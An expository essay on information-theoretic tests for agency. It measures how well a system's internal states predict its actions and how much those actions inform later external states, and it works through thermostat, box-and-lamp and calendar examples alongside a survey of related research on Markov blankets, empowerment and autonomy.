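# Predictive and control information across a boundary as a test for agency

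## The problem and the concepts it needs

Agency is the capacity of a system to steer what happens towards a goal. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists all use the word in roughly this sense (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*). This definition is good enough for familiar cases, such as telling a cat, which is an agent, from a stone, which is not. It is much harder to define the difference in a way that would still work for something nobody has seen before.

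One proposed test for agency uses only statistics. We draw a boundary around part of a larger system and measure how much information the states inside it give about what the part will do, and how much information its behavior gives about what happens outside afterwards. A stone should score low on both. A source of random noise may disturb its surroundings a great deal, but its internal states don't predict the disturbance, so it should score low on the first. An agent should score high on both. The test is attractive mainly because neither measurement requires specifying a goal. Stating it precisely requires some concepts from probability and information theory.

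### A world without labels

In *Unsupervised agent discovery*, Zarncke imagines a recording of a simulated world with characters in it. Whoever labels a column of the recording "player1_position" has already decided that there is a player and that this number belongs to it. Without the headings, the recording is only columns of numbers, and the problem is to work out which of them, if any, make up an agent. Intuition is a poor guide because it errs in both directions. People used to see intentions in the weather, and they may well miss an intention that has no single body. Zarncke considers the second mistake more dangerous.

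Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, raises the same difficulty about physics. The laws of nature are the same in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not. If those laws settle everything that happens, it is not obvious that the human makes anything happen. Yet the two volumes differ. Biehl notes, for example, that volumes without agents are usually far less dangerous. Since there is no extra ingredient in the volume with the human, the difference must lie in how states follow one another. A dynamical system is one in which a rule, possibly involving chance, takes each state to the next. The question is then what would show that one enclosed part of a dynamical system with no labels is an agent and not merely a thing.

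Having a goal is too weak a test for agency, because almost any system can be described as having one. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat, stuck on an output of 20 degrees, perfectly fits the description "its goal is 20 degrees". A rock can likewise be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out from a system's behaviour which reward (a numerical score for outcomes) the system is maximising. A reward of zero for everything is always a correct answer, because every possible behaviour maximises it.

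So anyone who starts from goals needs a further principle for ruling out the silly ones. One sensible principle is simplicity. *Agents and Devices* (2018) applies it to three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's mechanics directly predicts the parabola along which a stone falls, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the path has that shape. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the mechanical description is a vast list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is six words long. The thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about equally short. These verdicts seem right, but they come from comparing two descriptions that somebody has to write, and Abel and colleagues argue that no fact about the system determines which principle to compare them by.

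Beliefs are also a poor test for agency. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) gives the example of Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines that contain no internal model of anything but appear to pursue goals because of how an observer interprets them. Similarly, an observer can describe a plain feedback device as drawing inferences about the world, using a model the observer supplied.

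A test that takes goals, beliefs or rewards as given can only recognise agents that someone has already described as agents. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI alignment that tries to say mathematically what an agent is, would therefore like a test that doesn't assume them. Not everybody accepts this. Friston and Constant (2026) define agency as action that rests on beliefs and desires, follows coherently from a model of the world, and can be traced causally to internal states. Only the last requirement looks measurable without any psychology, at least until someone decides what counts as a belief. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) endorses no definition of agency. It proposes only a necessary condition, that a system transforms the information it receives irreversibly and that the transformation itself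 can change over time. A necessary condition is probably as much as a test built from statistics should aim for.

Even with goals left out, someone still has to choose a boundary and a set of variables, and Abel and colleagues consider both choices arbitrary too.

### The perception-action loop

A living-room thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature falls below 18 degrees and off when it rises above 20. Between those temperatures, it leaves the heating as it was, so it has to keep track of one fact, whether the heating is on.

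The external state E is the room, simplified to its temperature. The sensory variable S is the thermometer's reading, the internal state M is the stored fact about heating, and the action A is the heater being on or off. At each step, the temperature E_t determines the reading S_t. The reading and the stored state M_t together determine the next stored state, M_{t+1}, which determines whether the heater runs, A_{t+1}. The heater, the present temperature and the weather then determine the next temperature. S and A are the boundary variables, because everything that passes between inside and outside passes through them.

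It may look as though a label has crept back in, since somebody had to say which part was the sensor. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, show how to do without that. They begin with only two interacting processes, M and E. Two external states e₁ and e₂ count as the same sensor value if they have the same influence on what happens inside, whatever the inside is currently like:

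p(m′ | m, e₁) = p(m′ | m, e₂) for every present internal state m and next internal state m′.

The thermostat has three sensor values: below 18, between 18 and 20, and above 20. Room temperatures of 12 and 15 degrees give the same sensor value because they affect the controller in the same way. Actions are defined by the same rule in the other direction, so internal states that affect the room in the same way count as one action. If the controller also counted how often it had switched the heater on, it would have many more internal states but still only two actions. Biehl and Polani state a theorem that adding the sensor values S and actions A as explicit variables does not change the joint distribution of the internal state M and the environment E, so S and A only describe what the model already contains.

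The construction has two limits. It can find the surface of a part only after someone has picked out the part. It also yields a very minimal notion of action, since Biehl and Polani say that their actions need not be purposeful. The second limit is useful here because the test is meant to avoid assuming purpose.

### Measuring information

Four quantities do nearly all the work, and coins are enough to explain them.

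Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a variable is. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average entropy left in Y once X is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, wrongly one time in ten. The uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the call and about 0.47 bits after it, so the call gives about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. Mutual information is symmetric, and it does not show whether one variable influences the other. If two friends call the same toss, their calls share information even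 though neither friend influences the other.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is the information X adds about Y for someone who already knows Z. If both friends always call correctly, the second call gives 1 bit to a listener who hasn't heard the first and 0 bits to one who has. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. If two fair coins are tossed separately, the first result gives no information about the second. Once a listener knows that the coins match, the first result determines the second, so the mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

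Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce: C = max I(X;Y), with the maximum taken over all probability distributions p(x). Suppose a sender now lays a coin on a table by hand, and a short-sighted reader misreads it one time in ten. A sender who always shows heads conveys 0 bits. One who shows heads half the time conveys 0.53, and no other mixture does better, so the capacity is 0.53 bits even on a day when the sender shows nothing but heads. Mutual information describes the traffic that occurred; capacity describes what the road would bear. (Empowerment, a measure from artificial life, is a capacity of this kind between a system's actions and what it later senses.)

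### Watching an action and setting it

We can calculate all four quantities from a log of what a system did, but inferring the effects of actions from a log can be badly misleading. For example, suppose a thermostat controls the heating in a draughty house, and the chance of a warm room an hour from now is as follows.

| Room now | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 40% | 10% |
| Warm | 90% | 60% |

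The heater raises the chance of a warm room by 30 percentage points in both rows. If a simple thermostat runs the heater in every cold hour and in no warm one, then with these numbers the room ends up cold half the time. In the log, the room is warm after 40% of the hours with the heater on and after 60% of the hours with it off, so the heater appears to cool the room.

The error arises because the cold room causes the heating. To find out what the heater does, somebody has to override the thermostat and flip the switch at hours chosen without regard to the temperature. The room is then warm afterwards 65% of the time with the heater on (the average of 40 and 90) and 35% of the time with it off. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(A) to mean that someone sets the action A from outside the system, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Here P(warm | on)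 is 0.40, while P(warm | do(on)) is 0.65. A longer log would not help, because this thermostat never heats a warm room or leaves a cold one unheated, so two of the four entries in the table would stay blank.

People seem to know this instinctively. Zarncke notes that humans check whether something is an agent by prodding it to see if it evades. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), at Google DeepMind, give a formal causal definition of agency to model the incentives of AI systems. Zarncke cites their work as an example of what becomes possible when an investigator can intervene. An investigator who has only recorded data, such as the heater's log, cannot do so.

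### Why a boundary is not enough

The test begins by drawing a boundary, though a boundary alone may not settle whether a system is an agent. The usual formal definition of a boundary is the Markov blanket. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket between the inside M and the outside E if, given B, M provides no further information about E. In symbols, p(M, E | B) = p(M | B) p(E | B), or equivalently I(M;E|B) = 0.

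*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) traces the term to Pearl's work of 1988 on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from variables to the variables they influence. There the blanket of a set consists of its parents, its children, and the other parents of its children. The last group looks odd until one remembers the two coins. "They match" is a child of both coins, and anyone who knows it can read one coin off the other, so a blanket around the first coin has to include the second. (Some writers keep the name Markov boundary for the smallest set that does the job, as *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) mentions.)

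For the thermostat, the blanket is the thermometer reading plus the heater. If the controller also has its counter, however, the blanket's present state does not screen off the counter from conditions outside. A high count is evidence of a hard winter, and so possibly of frozen ground under the house, even to someone who knows the present reading and whether the heater is on. *Causal blankets* (2020) raises this difficulty for blankets defined at a single moment. One way to avoid this is to condition on the whole history of the boundary variables, as Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) do in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* by defining blankets over paths.

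Either way, a stone has a Markov blanket. The blanket is its surface, which separates the mineral interior from the weather and soil outside. Someone with a complete record of the surface would learn nothing more about the weather by drilling into the core. This created a problem for the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which defines a thing by its Markov blanket and then describes the inside as if it were inferring the outside. Supporters of the theory claim in *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) that essentially all physical systems have blankets. Others dispute this, but if it is true, having a blanket cannot distinguish an organism from anything else. The philosophers van Es and Kirchhoff call this the pebble challenge in *Between pebbles and organisms* (2021).

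Requiring a cleaner or more durable boundary makes agents harder to distinguish from other objects, because a pebble outlasts most organisms and has a cleaner boundary than they do. Living boundaries have to leak because, as Zarncke observes, an agent whose boundary let nothing through could not learn from its environment or communicate. Requiring that the parts belong together doesn't help much either. Biehl proposes to identify entities as patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable, but immediately concedes that soap bubbles qualify.

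A 2007 paper by Friston and Klaas Stephan already offered a way to distinguish a pebble from a living thing. A plant exchanges matter and energy with its environment and stays far from equilibrium, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. Van Es and Kirchhoff accept that this distinction has some merit, but point out that stones also exchange energy, since they release heat during the day and alter the paths that animals take. Friston and colleagues later proposed a distinction based on the direction of influence. They call a thing active if its blanket contains active states, which are boundary states through which the inside can affect the outside, and inert if it contains none. A stone then counts as inert, though this is an idealisation because a stone warmed by the sun passes heat from its interior to the air after dark.

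Even if the idealisation is harmless, having a blanket and active states is not enough to make something an agent. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024) notes in passing that an ordinary rock has no active states but a radioactive rock does. The radioactive rock has a blanket and steadily influences its surroundings, making a nearby Geiger counter click, but nobody would call it an agent. Even a physicist who knew the state of every nucleus in the rock could predict only the average rate of the clicks, not when the next one would come.

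## The two measurements and the verdicts they give

Telling the radioactive rock from an agent takes two measurements, one on each side of the actions.

### Two scores and their ceiling

Predictive information is the number of bits that the internal states give about the system's later actions:

predictive information = I(M_t; A_{t+k})

Control information is the number of bits that the actions give about later external states, beyond what the present external state already gives:

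control information = I(A_t; E_{t+k} | E_t)

The lag k is a number of time steps. The investigator chooses it, and it need not be the same in both formulas.

Without the condition on E_t, the second formula would make a cockerel that crows before dawn appear to have some control over the sun, because a sleeper behind closed shutters can learn about the coming sunrise from the crowing. The condition removes this apparent control, since someone who can already see the eastern sky learns nothing more about the sunrise from the crowing.

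Neither score can exceed H(A), the entropy of the action. For predictive information,

I(M_t; A_{t+k}) = H(A_{t+k}) − H(A_{t+k} | M_t) ≤ H(A_{t+k}),

because the uncertainty left over after learning M_t cannot be negative. For control information,

I(A_t; E_{t+k} | E_t) = H(A_t | E_t) − H(A_t | E_t, E_{t+k}) ≤ H(A_t | E_t) ≤ H(A_t).

The first inequality holds for the same reason as before, and the second holds because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. If the system's statistics stay the same over time, the action has the same entropy at every step, so neither score can exceed H(A).

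A stone scores zero on predictive information, even though it is very easy to predict, because there is no uncertainty about what it will do, so looking inside it removes none. A recording of a person sitting perfectly still throughout would, like the stone, score zero on both measurements, so the test can only recognise an agent that does more than one thing during the recording.

The ceiling also makes it risky to compare raw scores between systems with different repertoires. A system with two possible actions can score at most 1 bit, while one with 1,024 equally likely actions can reach 10. Dividing each score by H(A) gives a fraction between 0 and 1, which is easier to compare. For the stone, though, the fraction is 0/0, so this method has to exclude systems that never vary their action.

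### A box and a lamp

Suppose a box has a single output, either on or off, and a lamp stands outside it. At each step, the lamp matches the box's previous output with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. The box receives no information about the lamp. Both scores use a lag of one step.

When the box is working, it stores a fresh bit at every step, equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of all earlier bits. At the next step it acts on that bit, switching its output on for a 1 and off for a 0, so the action has an entropy of 1 bit. The next action can be predicted with certainty from the stored bit, so H(A|M) = 0 and the predictive information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

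To find the control information, start with the uncertainty about the lamp. The lamp will be on with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Seeing the lamp now doesn't reduce it, because the lamp's present state reflects an earlier, unrelated bit. Once the action is known, all that remains is the 10% chance that the lamp does the opposite. The entropy of a 10:90 chance is

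h(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

The control information is therefore 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits. An experimenter who set the output by flipping a coin would get the same figure, since the box's bits do not depend on the lamp. For the thermostat in the draughty house, watching the output and setting it gave different answers.

Now change one thing at a time.

If the output jams at "on", the box scores 0 on both measurements, like a stone. The lamp still goes off one time in ten, but the output no longer varies, so it can't give information about when that happens.

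If the box tosses a fair coin at the moment of acting and ignores its stored bit, its internal states beforehand give no information about the action, so the predictive information is 0. The lamp follows the output just as well as before, so the control information is still 0.531.

If somebody cuts the cable to the lamp but leaves the box unchanged, the stored bit still determines the output, so the predictive information stays at 1. The control information is 0 because the lamp now goes on and off independently of the box.

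Finally, suppose the working box has a faulty contact, so that one time in ten the output is the opposite of the stored bit. The action is still on half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit, but knowing the stored bit now leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the action, so the predictive information falls to 0.531 bits. The control information does not change, because the lamp follows the output even when the output is wrong.

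| System | Predictive information (bits) | Control information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stone, or box with a jammed output | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipping box | 0 | 0.531 |
| Box with the cable cut | 1 | 0 |
| Working box | 1 | 0.531 |
| Working box with a 10% slip | 0.531 | 0.531 |

These cases fill all four combinations of low and high scores.

| | Low control information | High control information |
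|---|---|---|
| **Low predictive information** | Inert thing: the stone | Noise source: the coin-flipping box, the radioactive rock |
| **High predictive information** | Disconnected mechanism: the box with the cable cut | Candidate agent: the working box, with or without the slip |

The bottom left cell is the least intuitive. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected crossing button belongs there if the external states are the traffic lights, because her intention predicts the press very well but the press has no effect on the lights. She is obviously still an agent. Her low score covers only one action and one part of the world. She would move to the bottom right cell if the external states included the person waiting next to her, who sees her press the button and so doesn't press it. A verdict from the table therefore always depends on which actions and external states someone chose to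 record.

The verdict also depends on the lag. With a lag of two steps, every score in the lamp example is zero, because by then the box has replaced the stored bit and the lamp depends on a newer action. An investigator who tried only that lag would put the working box in the same cell as the stone.

### Why one number is not enough

Each score misses one of the differences that matter. Predictive information is 1 bit for both the working box and the box with the cable cut, and control information is 0.531 bits for both the working box and the coin-flipping box. Adding the two scores doesn't help much. The box with the cable cut gets almost the same total as the box with the slip (1 bit and 1.062 bits), though the first has no effect on the lamp and the second usually switches it according to its stored bit.

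A more sophisticated single number also fails to distinguish the two boxes. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ratio called bi-predictability, which is the information that a system's internal state and action together give about the outcome, divided by the sum of the entropies of the state, the action and the outcome. For the working box, with the stored bit as the state and the lamp as the outcome, the ratio is 0.531/3, or about 0.18. If the coin-flipping box also holds a stored bit, which it ignores, its ratio is exactly the same. The lamp depends only on the action, so the ratio doesn't measure whether the action depends on the stored bit.

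Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that different failures can produce similar ratios, so they add a second number to tell them apart. This number is the uncertainty about the outcome given the state and action, minus the uncertainty about the state and action given the outcome. It distinguishes the two boxes, which the ratio alone does not. For the working box it is 0.469 − 0.469 = 0. For the coin-flipping box it is 0.469 − 1.469 = −1, because someone who sees the lamp learns nothing about the ignored bit.

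A contributor to an online forum about AI alignment suggested another test that uses only one quantity: an agent is something that exchanges information with the world across its boundary at a rate within a certain band. The lower limit excludes rocks, which exchange too little, and the upper limit excludes pure noise. The contributor was not satisfied with the idea and doubted that it adequately described agents made up of smaller agents. It is appealing, though, because living things do seem to lie somewhere between a crystal and a gas.

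The lower limit works well enough. The upper limit relies on noise sending more information across the boundary than agents do, and there is no reason to expect that. The coin-flipping box and the working box both send 0.531 bits per step to the lamp, so any band that includes one includes the other. An encrypted radio transmitter is an even harder case, because good encryption makes a signal look like noise to anyone without the key. An upper limit low enough to exclude noise would therefore also exclude the transmitter. Yet someone who could see the message and the key inside the transmitter could predict every symbol. The transmitter differs from a noise source in where its signal comes from, and measuring the amount of signal can't detect that.

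The coin-flipping box takes nothing in, so a defender of the band might reply that it fails because "exchange" goes both ways. But then the box fails because its inward flow is below the lower limit. The upper limit plays no part in excluding it, and the proposal has become a test with two numbers.

### Turning two scores into a verdict

To reach a verdict or rank candidates, one still has to combine the two scores. The simplest rule sets a threshold for each score and requires a system to pass both. Other rules take the smaller score or multiply the two. All three rules reject the stone, the coin-flipping box and the box with the cable cut, as long as the thresholds are above zero, but they differ on the remaining two systems.

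| System | Both scores at least 0.5? | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working box | Yes | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Working box with a 10% slip | Yes | 0.531 | 0.282 |

With two thresholds, improving a system that already passes doesn't change its verdict, and the verdict depends heavily on where the thresholds are set. If both were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the working box would fail because of a fault in the lamp. Thresholds in bits are also unfair to small systems, since a box with two actions can't pass a threshold of 2 bits however well it works. Setting the thresholds at exactly zero would avoid choosing a number, but then almost everything would pass, because even a tiny score is above zero. A real stone would pass, for example, because it is slightly warmer on some days than on others and gives off slightly more heat on those days.

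The minimum rises only when the lower of the two measurements does. Repairing the faulty contact in the slipping box doesn't raise its minimum, because the lamp limits it just as much. Using the minimum is reasonable for deciding whether a system has both properties to a given degree, but less so for deciding which of two boxes is better made.

The product does change with the repair, and it rises in proportion to either score. But a large score can make up for a very small one. A system with 10 bits of predictive information and 0.1 bits of control information has hardly any influence on its surroundings, yet its product is 1, the same as for a system with 1 bit of each. The minimum is 0.1 for the first system and 1 for the second.

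The product also grows disproportionately when one boundary encloses separate systems. Drawing one boundary around two working boxes, each with its own lamp, doubles the scores to 2 and 1.062 and doubles their minimum, but it quadruples the product from 0.531 to 2.124. A search for agents that picked the boundary with the highest product would therefore tend to lump separate systems together. Taking the square root of the product reduces the growth to a doubling, and dividing the scores by H(A) before multiplying them removes it.

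If a single figure is needed, the minimum of the two fractions is probably the safest, because a high minimum guarantees that both are high. Reporting both fractions is better, because a minimum of zero doesn't distinguish a noise source from a disconnected mechanism. None of these rules checks whether the part of the action that the inside predicts is also the part that affects the outside.

### Where the pair comes from

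Nobody appears to have published a test for agency that combines exactly these two quantities, but researchers have studied each one before, and several have proposed a similar combined test.

The inside half goes back at least to *Autonomy* (2008), in which Nils Bertschinger and colleagues measured how much a system's present state reveals about its next state, given the history of the environment. Biehl separates two components in this measure: the environment's history does not determine what the system does, and the system's own state does. Noise has only the first component, so a coin-flipper already scores zero on this measure.

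Bertschinger and colleagues also found a problem with conditioning on the environment. It works if the system cannot influence its environment. But if the system fully controls its environment, the environment's history is largely a record of what the system did, so conditioning on it removes what they wanted to measure. In that case they recommend not conditioning on the environment. When influence runs both ways, one cannot tell from the observed correlations which side is responsible, so they use a causal version of the measure, which requires knowing how the parts interact. Predictive information as defined here does not condition on the environment, so it can be high for a system that only passes on what it has just received.

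Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, turned this into a test with two quantities, though they were looking for biological individuals, not agents. The first quantity is I(X_{t+1}; X_t), where X is the state of the whole system. It measures how much information the system's present gives about its future, and an individual should score high on it. The second is I(X_{t+1}; E_t | X_t), the new information that flows in from the environment, and an individual should score low on it. They too needed a second quantity, because the first can never fall when the boundary expands to take in more of the world. Their test has no separate variable for actions. In the lamp example, cutting the cable would change neither quantity, so the test could not distinguish a working box from a disconnected one.

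The outside half appears in *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, by Biehl, Salge and Polani. They measured how much one process reveals about the next state of another, beyond what the second process's present state reveals. This is control information when the first process is the action, the second is the environment, and the lag is one step. They took the formula from earlier work on transfer entropy, a general measure of directed information flow, and called the result "apparent control" because the real causes in their models lie in an underlying physics. They also required the first process to predict the second as well as the underlying physics does. This again makes a pair of conditions, but they offered it as one building block for an artificial agent, such as a sensor writing to a memory, and said that a complete agent would need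 more.

Some researchers define agency by only one half of the test. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, defines it as the extent to which internal mechanisms, as opposed to outside influences, determine a system's actions. By that definition, the box with the cable cut has as much agency as the working box. Her survey of measures includes empowerment, but as a separate quantity rather than the other half of a test. Friston and Constant come closer to using both halves, because they require that actions be traceable to internal states and also use empowerment to assess agency. Hafez and colleagues require that the system affect what happens next, which resembles control information, but their other main condition is that the internal state leave the action partly open, and the working box would fail it.

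The closest match is *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, by Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025). They define plasticity as the influence of a system's observations on its later actions, and empowerment as the influence of its actions on its later observations. They measure both with directed information, which adds up, over all steps, how much one sequence tells us about the next element of a second sequence beyond what the second sequence's own past tells us. They speculate that something with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero, and leave a full defence for later work.

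Their own theorems raise a problem for this conjecture. Abel and colleagues prove that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, so whenever a system has both, its environment does too. If the thermostat is an agent by this standard, so is the living room. The two-score test does not guarantee this symmetry. In the lamp example, the box passes, but the lamp fails because it has no influence on the box. Even so, a room whose temperature affects a thermostat might well score above zero on both counts.

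The two pairs also differ in whether a system can score the maximum on both measures at once. If the lamp followed the box without error, the working box would score 1 bit on each measure, the highest possible. But the sum of plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of time is limited, so more of one can mean less of the other. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the light can influence what the mouse does next, but the mouse can't influence the light. In each later room the lever is more likely to work. In the last room it controls the light completely, so the mouse can learn nothing from the light except the result of its own behaviour.

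The limit exists because directed information counts only what an action adds to past observations. If a machine's actions follow entirely from what it has observed, they add nothing, and the empowerment of its actual behaviour is zero. Such a machine can still count as empowered if the calculation covers every behaviour its inputs and outputs allow. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), which builds on these definitions, also presents the original form of empowerment as conditioned on the system's present state, much as control information is conditioned on the present external state.

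The most important difference, though, is between the first measures in each pair. Plasticity measures whether the outside world influences the system's actions, while predictive information measures whether the actions come from the system's internal states. Suppose the working box reads its bits from a tape recorded years ago. Its plasticity is zero because nothing it could observe would change what it does, but its predictive information is still 1 bit because anyone who can read the tape knows what the box will do next.

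## From internal states to actions: predictive information

High predictive information doesn't show how the internal states came to contain information about later actions. That information may have been copied from a sensor a moment ago or stored for years, as in the box that reads its bits from an old tape. To distinguish these cases, an investigator can vary the lag and take into account what the system has sensed.

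### How far ahead the action is settled

Despite their different scores, the working box and the coin-flipping box from the lamp example both act at random and differ only in how long before acting they draw the bit. If an engineer delays the coin-flipping box's output by one step, so that the box has to store the result of the toss, its predictive information at lag one rises from 0 to 1 bit, but nobody would think the delay had made it an agent.

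At short lags, a high predictive information score may reflect only a delay inside the device, because almost any device has some part that changes just before its output does. For example, if a single boundary encloses a radioactive rock, a Geiger counter and a slow loudspeaker, the counter's internal state will predict the next click very well at lags shorter than the loudspeaker's delay.

Calculating the score at many lags is more informative because it shows how quickly the score falls. Suppose a box stores a bit that has a one in ten chance of flipping at each step. As before, the box acts on the bit one step later. At lag k, the bit has had k − 1 chances to flip, so the probability that the action differs from the bit the investigator saw is (1 − 0.8^(k−1))/2. The predictive information is 1 bit at lag one, 0.53 at lag two, 0.32 at lag three and 0.08 at lag six. For the original working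 box, it is already 0 at lag two.

If nothing enters a system from outside and its statistics stay the same over time, the score cannot increase as the lag grows, because the present internal state can affect a later action only through the internal states in between. Each step can lose information about the present state but cannot restore it.

### Taking out the reflex

Suppose a shop awning's controller stores each reading from a light sensor and opens or closes the awning one minute later. It is sunny half the time, and the weather has a 10% chance of changing each minute. While a new reading comes in, the controller still holds the previous one. That old reading gives 0.531 bits of information about what the awning will do next, but only because the weather is usually the same as it was a minute ago.

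Conditioning on the present sensory input removes this score:

sensor-conditioned predictive information = I(M_t; A_{t+k} | S_t)

The new reading determines the awning's next move, so at lag one the old reading adds no information and the score is 0. Any pure reflex scores 0 for the same reason.

The living-room thermostat keeps part of its score, because between 18 and 20 degrees its next action depends on its stored record of whether the heating is on. If the room is in this range 60% of the time, and the heating is on for half of that time, the score is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 bits.

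Conditioning can also uncover internal information that the plain score misses. Albantakis used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that follow a path marked with turn symbols. In the easy version of the task, each symbol always meant the same direction. In the harder versions, the simulation assigned the meanings at random in each trial, so a network that relied on the symbols had to infer and store their meanings. If left and right turns are equally common, the symbols' meanings alone give no information about the network's next turn, but the meanings and the current symbol together determine it.

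Albantakis measured how much information a network's hidden and motor units carry about their own next states, given the last four sensor readings, which is close to the conditioned score. Among the networks that completed all the paths, the result was close to 0 bits for the easy task and about 1 bit for the harder ones. It hardly varied between networks that had evolved for the same task, even though their wiring differed a lot. The measure therefore seems to capture how much memory a task requires, not how a particular network provides it.

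Albantakis suspects that conditioning on more past readings would shrink the 1 bit towards zero, because the networks got it from their sensors. With a long enough history, she argues, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. The boxes show why that would be a perverse test for agency. Given the full history of its readings, the thermostat scores 0, because the last reading outside the middle range shows whether the heating is on. The working box has no sensors, so it keeps its whole bit, even though that bit is a coin toss. She concludes that memory should not be discounted altogether, because it frees a system from the immediate situation. For a test of agency, conditioning on the present reading alone seems about right.

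Even that much conditioning can lower the score for competent behaviour. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, trained a program to collect food that appeared in the corners of a small grid. They defined its internal state as the corners it was heading for. As the program improved, its internal state added less and less to the information that the food's position already gave about its next internal state. When the food rarely disappeared before the program arrived, the best policy was always to go after it, and by the end of training the internal state added nothing. A low conditioned score is therefore weak evidence against agency, and it makes sense to report the plain score next to it.

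### Which internal variables are memory

The conditioned score treats the inside as a whole. Zarncke proposes a measure that picks out the individual variables that serve as memory. In the notation used here, the score of an internal variable m is

Δ_m(k) = I(m_{t−k}; M_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, M_t∖{m}),

where M_t∖{m} stands for all the internal variables except m. This is the information that the value of m from k steps ago gives about the next internal state, for someone who already knows the present sensory input, the present action and everything else inside. Zarncke thinks of memory as a compressed record of past inputs that informs later actions.

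He warns that a variable may look like memory merely because it changes slowly. The formula conditions on the present value of every internal variable except m, so if m barely changes, its old value is a good guide to its next one, which is part of M_{t+1}. Rust inside a thermostat would therefore score well, even if it never affected the heating.

Another problem with the formula is that the thermostat's real memory, the stored fact about the heating, scores 0, because anyone who can see the heater, A_t, already knows what is stored. In the version of the thermostat that also counts how often it has switched the heating on, the count scores well because it changes slowly and nothing else reveals it, even though it never affects the heating.

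Predicting the next action, and dropping the present action from the condition, puts the two variables in the right order:

I(m_{t−k}; A_{t+1} | S_t, M_t∖{m})

At k = 0, the stored fact now has a positive score, while the count and the rust score 0. The score is the sensor-conditioned predictive information for a single variable, and raising k shows how long the variable has held the information it contributes.

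Some slow variables would still pass, such as a weakening spring that makes the switch stick. The test could also require m to carry information about earlier sensory input, since a memory has to be written as well as read. That would exclude a spring that weakens with age, but possibly not one that weakens with use.

Storing the same fact in two places causes the opposite mistake. Each copy scores 0 because its score is conditioned on the other copy. An investigator would have to test groups of variables as well as single ones, and the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of variables. When Zarncke published the measure, he had not yet added it to his program for finding agents, so there are no results to show how much these problems matter in practice.

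### Sealed off or well informed

Sensory input is only the part of the outside world that reaches the system. Comparing the two measures in *Autonomy* brings in the rest. Both concern the next internal state rather than the next action, and only the second conditions on the environment's history:

A* = I(M_t; M_{t+1})

A_m = I(M_t; M_{t+1} | E_t, E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m})

A system can do well on A* for two different reasons. Imagine two large batches of four-page calendars, with one page for each season. Every calendar turns a page at the end of each season, without contact with the weather. The manufacturer set the first batch to the correct season and the second batch at random.

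| Quantity, in bits | Set correctly | Set at random |
|---|---|---|
| A*: present page and next page | 2 | 2 |
| A_0: the same, given the present season | 0 | 2 |
| Flow from the season to the next page, given the present page | 0 | 0 |
| Difference A* − A_0 | 2 | 0 |

Each calendar's current page determines its next page. The third row gives J = I(E_t; M_{t+1} | M_t), the information the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state provides. A system is informationally closed when J is zero. The calendars set at random are closed because they are independent of the seasons, and those set correctly are closed because they already contain everything the season could reveal about their next page.

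The last row distinguishes the two. Bertschinger and Eckehard Olbrich called this quantity non-trivial informational closure, and Albantakis describes it as the extent to which a system models its environment. She adds that a high value does not guarantee a low flow of information into the system, so one has to check J separately. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, explain that one attraction of the idea is that it may capture modelling without requiring any explicit representation inside the system. A calendar, for example, contains no diagram of the Earth's orbit. But the manufacturer supplied the calendar's information about the seasons, and the value would be the same if the calendar had learned it by itself.

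A system may also close itself off through its own behaviour. In *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance*, Masumori and Ikegami (2023) report experiments in which simulated networks of neurons that avoid stimuli became informationally closed. A high score on predictive information may therefore reflect avoidance, because an animal that hides from all stimuli may also become easier to predict from its internal states.

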